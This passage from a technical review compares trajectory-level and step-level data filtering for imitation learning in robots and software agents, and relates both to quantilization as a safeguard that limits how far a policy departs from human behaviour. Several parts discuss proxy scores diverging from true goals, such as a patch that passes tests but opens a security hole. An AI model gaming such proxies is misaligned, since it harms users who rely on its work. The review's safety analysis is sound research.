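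Filtering clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, and only at p = 0.01, which leaves about 38 attempts. Carey expected this result because people who leaned further forward also tended to hop better, so the kept attempts were better. The result shows that filtering works when the score reflects how well people perform, even if maximizing it leads to a fall.

The quantilizer's guarantee covers only Video Pinball, where the hidden part of the true goal is a penalty and never a bonus. The disappointing result there doesn't contradict the theory, which limits hidden harm but doesn't guarantee better results than imitation. Points also showed no clear trend as p shrank, so the trained policies apparently failed to reproduce the better play in the kept attempts. A shortage of data may be part of the reason, since only 38 pinball attempts remain at p = 0.1 and only four at p = 0.01. *Reliable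 Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) avoids this loss of data by giving high-scoring attempts more weight instead of discarding the rest.

Two details of the training weaken the experiments as a test of the 1/p cap. In Mountain Car and Hopper, the policy was a small network with two layers of 20 units that saw only the current state, so it might not have reproduced the full effect of selecting whole attempts. In Hopper, the policy also averaged its actions instead of sampling them. The players used keys that pushed each of three joints forward, backward or not at all. The network predicted the probability of each option, and the system applied the average. If 70% of players would push a joint forward and 30% would leave it alone, the system pushes it forward with 0.7 of full force, which no player could do. The only clear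 gain over plain imitation was in Hopper, so it came from a policy that the cap doesn't cover. The comparison is still fair, because the plain imitator averaged its actions too.

### Dropping whole robot demonstrations

Robot demonstrations often all succeed, so a designer who wants the best ones needs something other than the outcome to rank them by. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, rank them by how easy they should be to imitate. Their method, DemInf, estimates the mutual information between situations S and actions A:

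I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A|S).

Here H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, not human probability. The first term is large if the demonstrator does many different things, and the second is small if the situation makes the next action predictable. DemInf estimates how much each step contributes to the total, averages these contributions over each demonstration and keeps the demonstrations with the highest averages.

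Hejna and colleagues tested this on RoboMimic, a simulated benchmark with 300 human demonstrations per task from operators of differing skill. Filtering raised the success rate by more than 10% on a task where the robot moved a can. On a task where it fitted a nut onto a peg, DemInf was the only filter they tested that improved on using all the data. On real robots, keeping the best half of the demonstrations worked better than keeping a random half. But in one task, putting a pen in a cup, using every demonstration worked slightly better than using the best half. Hejna and colleagues suggest this harder task needed more data, even of poor quality.

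DemInf gives every step a score, but Hejna and colleagues chose not to use it to filter single steps. A robot arm's free movement toward an object is easy to predict, while the exact moment to close the gripper is hard. A filter on single steps would therefore keep the free movement and drop the grasp, which the task requires. Averaging the scores over the whole demonstration avoids this, since every successful attempt has to include a grasp. One weakness of averaging is that long pauses are predictable and can raise the average.

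### Dropping single steps from robot demonstrations

A demonstration may contain a failed grasp followed by a good recovery. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SCIZOR*, try to remove the failed grasp and keep the recovery. Their filter scores steps by progress:

1. Train a network to look at two video frames from a demonstration and estimate how much time passed between them.
2. Apply it to the start and end of every two-second stretch. If the frames look only half a second apart, the robot is 1.5 seconds behind schedule.
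3. Divide each delay among the steps in that stretch, and add a discounted share of earlier delays.
4. Average each step's result with the mean for its whole demonstration.
5. Drop steps whose final score exceeds a fixed threshold.

A second filter drops steps that nearly duplicate others in both video and actions. Zhang and colleagues say the discounting in step 3 catches actions that lead to later trouble, but their formula carries a delay forward to the steps after it, not back to the steps that caused it.

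Zhang and colleagues compared SCIZOR with DemInf and with random deletion, removing the same share of data with each method (29.6% on RoboMimic). On RoboMimic, DemInf did best, with success rates of 88.9% on the can task and 41.4% on the nut task. SCIZOR reached 84.0% and 40.8%, and random deletion 78.0% and 32.2%. They attribute DemInf's lead to each RoboMimic operator being consistently good, middling or poor, which makes whole demonstrations the natural unit to drop.

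The order reversed on Sirius-Fleet, a collection of 1,500 real-robot attempts. A trained policy acts and a person intervenes to correct it, so good and bad steps are mixed within the same attempt. The table gives success rates in percent after removing 7.9% of the data, with averages calculated from the eight tasks.

| Task | All data | Random deletion | DemInf | SCIZOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book to caddy | 40.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
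| Cup to caddy | 65.0 | 65.0 | 53.3 | 73.3 |
| Bowl to plate | 65.0 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 93.3 |
| Mug to plate | 35.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 83.3 |
| Mug to basket | 35.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| Bowl to basket | 60.0 | 70.0 | 76.7 | 96.7 |
| Mug to oven tray | 35.0 | 30.0 | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| Bread to plate | 50.0 | 35.0 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| Average | 48.1 | 45.0 | 59.2 | 79.6 |

Each training run had only ten trials per task, so the individual results are imprecise. But SCIZOR matched or beat DemInf on all eight tasks, and a 20-point difference in the average is too large to be explained by the small number of trials.

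SCIZOR also helped on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot attempts. Success at picking up a can rose from 27.0% to 39.5%, and success at moving one object next to another rose from 13.1% to 16.7%. Zhang and colleagues chose their thresholds using this collection and RoboMimic, so Sirius-Fleet is a better test.

SCIZOR isn't a pure step filter, because half of each step's score comes from its whole demonstration. Zhang and colleagues tested what happens without that half:

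| Task | Step score only | Step and demonstration scores |
|---|---|---|
| RoboMimic, can | 81.3 | 87.3 |
| RoboMimic, nut | 36.0 | 37.2 |
| Open X-Embodiment, pick up can | 21.8 | 30.9 |
| Open X-Embodiment, move near | 12.4 | 17.5 |

The mixture did better every time, though the results for picking up a can on Open X-Embodiment have uncertainties of about eight points each. A demonstration's overall quality apparently says something about each of its steps that two seconds of video don't show. (The 87.3% for the RoboMimic can task differs from the 84.0% in the comparison with DemInf, although both figures are for the full method.)

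The progress score is based on a task advancing at a steady pace. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it would be wrong for stirring a pot or waiting for food to cook. When they inspected the steps that SCIZOR flagged, the three largest categories were slow motion, pauses and failed grasps. People also slow down to be careful. If an operator moves slowly past a glass, a score based on progress could mark those steps for removal, and the trained robot might then pass the glass at full speed.

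### Adding the good parts of failed runs

Developers often train software agents by letting a stronger model attempt many tasks, keeping the successful runs and training a weaker model on them. This is trajectory filtering with a model as the demonstrator. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the failed runs also contain anything worth copying.

The experiment started from about 25,000 recorded attempts at fixing software bugs, 39% of them successful, and sampled 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures. Another language model, the critic, labeled each step as good, unnecessary or harmful without being told whether the run succeeded. Training then *masked* the harmful steps, so the weaker model still saw them as part of the history but did not learn to produce them.

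The table shows how many problems the trained model solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. We use the benchmark here only to compare training sets.

| Training data | Runs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 7.0% |
| Failed runs, every step | 5,000 | 28.5% |
| Failed runs, harmful steps masked | 5,000 | 29.7% |
| Successful and failed runs, every step | 10,000 | 28.5% |
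| Successful runs, every step | 5,000 | 30.9% |
| Successful runs, plus failed runs with harmful steps masked | 10,000 | 32.2% |
| Successful and failed runs, harmful steps masked in both | 10,000 | 29.4% |

Most of the improvement came from imitating the stronger model, whether or not its runs succeeded. Training only on failed runs raised the share of tasks solved from 7.0% to 28.5%, and training on successful runs instead added only 2.4 points. A run that fails because of one wrong edit can still show how to search the code, use the tools and run tests.

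Adding masked failures to the successes gained another 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3. This effect is small, since two models trained on the same data with different random seeds differ by 1.1 points on average. Slinko and colleagues checked the effect by training several models on failed runs alone, where masking gained 1.1 points. The extra failures also seem to have made the model more consistent without widening the range of problems it could solve. The model trained on successes alone and the one also trained on masked failures both solved 45.8% of problems at least once in seven tries.

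The comparison also changes the amount of data, because the better model learned from twice as many runs. The full collection held about 9,750 successes, enough to train a model on nearly twice as many successful runs. Without results from such a model, we can't tell whether adding failed runs helps more than adding successful ones, or only more than adding nothing.

Masking steps in the successful runs as well lowered the result from 32.2% to 29.4%. The critic's errors may be one cause. On 444 hand-labeled steps, it flagged only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. But it flagged only 4.1% of the steps in successful runs, which seems too few to cause such a large drop alone. Differences between training runs may account for some of it.

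### When step filters help successful runs

Masking steps in successful runs worked much better for agents that operate a web browser. *WebSTAR* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) ran OpenAI's computer-use model 16 times on each of 1,326 web tasks and kept the 13,338 attempts that another model judged successful. A grader, o4-mini, then scored every step from 0 to 10 based on whether the step helped, and lowered the score if it could identify a clearly better alternative.

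Training on all 97,000 steps from the successful attempts gave an average success rate of 29.9%, while training on only the 46,000 steps that scored above 5 gave 39.6%.

The difference from the software study probably has two causes. Over half of the steps in the web attempts fell below the cutoff, so there was far more to remove. The grader was also better at finding bad steps. People judged 48 of 100 sampled steps to be bad, and the grader caught 37 of those (77%). The software critic caught 28%, though the two studies define a bad step differently.

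He and colleagues also compared the two filters at equal numbers of training steps. Filtering single steps already did better at around 25,000 training steps, and its lead grew with more data. But making the filter stricter soon stopped helping. With 100,000 training steps, the success rate on one benchmark was 29.7% at a cutoff of 2, 43.3% at 5 and 42.5% at 8.

A filter can avoid a critic's mistakes if the environment itself reports errors. *SWE-Lego* (2026) searches the terminal output of software agents for error messages and masks the steps that caused them. It makes an exception for errors that occur while the agent is reproducing a bug or running tests, since those are expected. This masking improved the trained model's score by more than two points. *Let It Flow* (2025) also masks every turn that triggers a tool error.

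In *EvoCUA*, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026) mask redundant steps in successful computer-use runs. They report that a model trained without aggressive filtering becomes fragile and may, for example, click the same spot endlessly. The training stage that included the masking raised success by about three points, but they didn't test the masking separately from the rest of that stage.

### Why mistakes should stay in the history

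Trajectory filtering discards many examples of recovery from mistakes, and deleting single steps can damage the examples that remain. If a baker adds too much water and then fixes the dough, deleting the first step leaves a record in which the baker adds flour for no apparent reason. If the first step is masked instead, the policy still sees the wet dough and learns how to respond to it, without learning to add too much water.

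*SWE-Mirror* (2025) compared ways to handle errors when training on software agents' successful runs. Masking the errors worked better than deleting them or training on every step, for models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Masking's advantage grew with the amount of data.

Filtering out every demonstration that contains an error can also remove useful training data. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) trained agents to analyze satellite images, using either flawless expert runs or successful runs that included failed attempts and recoveries. The agents trained on the runs with recoveries made fewer tool-use errors and completed more tasks, even when training included the mistaken steps.

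*Iris* (2026), on training a search agent, filters both whole runs and individual turns. It first drops runs that are wrong, trivial or stuck in loops. A language model then judges the turns in the remaining runs, but the filter masks at most 10% of the turns in any run, which limits the harm from an overly strict judge.

### Dropping steps is not the same as quantilizing actions

All of these step filters act on the training data, whereas per-action quantilization selects actions while the system runs. We can compare the two by considering the policy that a perfect learner would learn from the filtered steps.

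Let w(h,a) be the chance that the filter keeps action a after history h, and let k(h) be the share of all actions it keeps there. If the policy imitates the kept actions exactly, then

Q(a|h) = H(a|h) × w(h,a)/k(h).

This is the formula for trajectory filtering with V(h,a) and V(h) replaced by the filter's decisions about single steps. No action becomes more than 1/k(h) times as common as it was among the demonstrators. A per-action quantilizer sets this limit to 1/r in every situation, while a filter with one threshold for the whole dataset sets no limit in any particular situation.

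Suppose a filter drops only 8% of all recorded baking steps but drops 95 of the 100 responses to soaked dough, because every response there looks slow. The five remaining responses become twenty times as common in that situation. A quantilizer with r = 0.92 could make them at most 1.09 times as common. The quantile filter in the previous section is closer to run-time quantilization because it keeps about the same fraction of responses in every situation.

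A data filter scores only recorded steps, and people can inspect what it removed before training starts. A quantilizer scores actions at run time, including in new situations, where nobody has checked how well its scorer works.

### Equal data is not an equal budget

In the comparisons between step and trajectory filters, the step filters can also depart further from the demonstrators. In the Sirius-Fleet comparison, SCIZOR and DemInf each removed 7.9% of the data. Dropping 7.9% of whole attempts makes each remaining attempt at most 1/0.921 ≈ 1.09 times as common. If a filter instead drops 7.9% of the actions in every situation, the same factor applies at every step, so over 100 steps it can make an attempt 1/0.921^100 ≈ 3,750 times as common. The KL divergence from the demonstrators is then at most 0.08 nats for the trajectory filter and 8.2 nats for the step filter.

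The gap is even wider in the web study. If the filter keeps the same share everywhere, keeping 46,000 of 97,000 steps allows a factor of about 2.1 per step, which compounds to about three million over a typical 20-step attempt. Training both models on the same number of steps doesn't remove this difference.

The trained policies may have departed from the demonstrators much less than these limits allow. None of the studies of DemInf, SCIZOR, Step Rejection Fine-Tuning or WebSTAR measured that departure in KL divergence or probability ratios. The closest they came to comparing policies at equal departure was training them on equal amounts of data. Their results therefore show that dropping single steps can produce more capable policies, but not that it yields more capability for a given departure from human behavior.

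These four studies also judged the trained policies by whether they completed the task, so they offer little evidence about harms that this measure misses. A software patch that passes the tests but opens a security hole counts as a success. Carey did measure the difference between the score and the true goal, as did Everitt and colleagues in their grid world. But Carey tested only whole-attempt filtering, and Everitt and colleagues tested selection among states, so neither experiment compared whole-attempt filtering with per-action quantilization.
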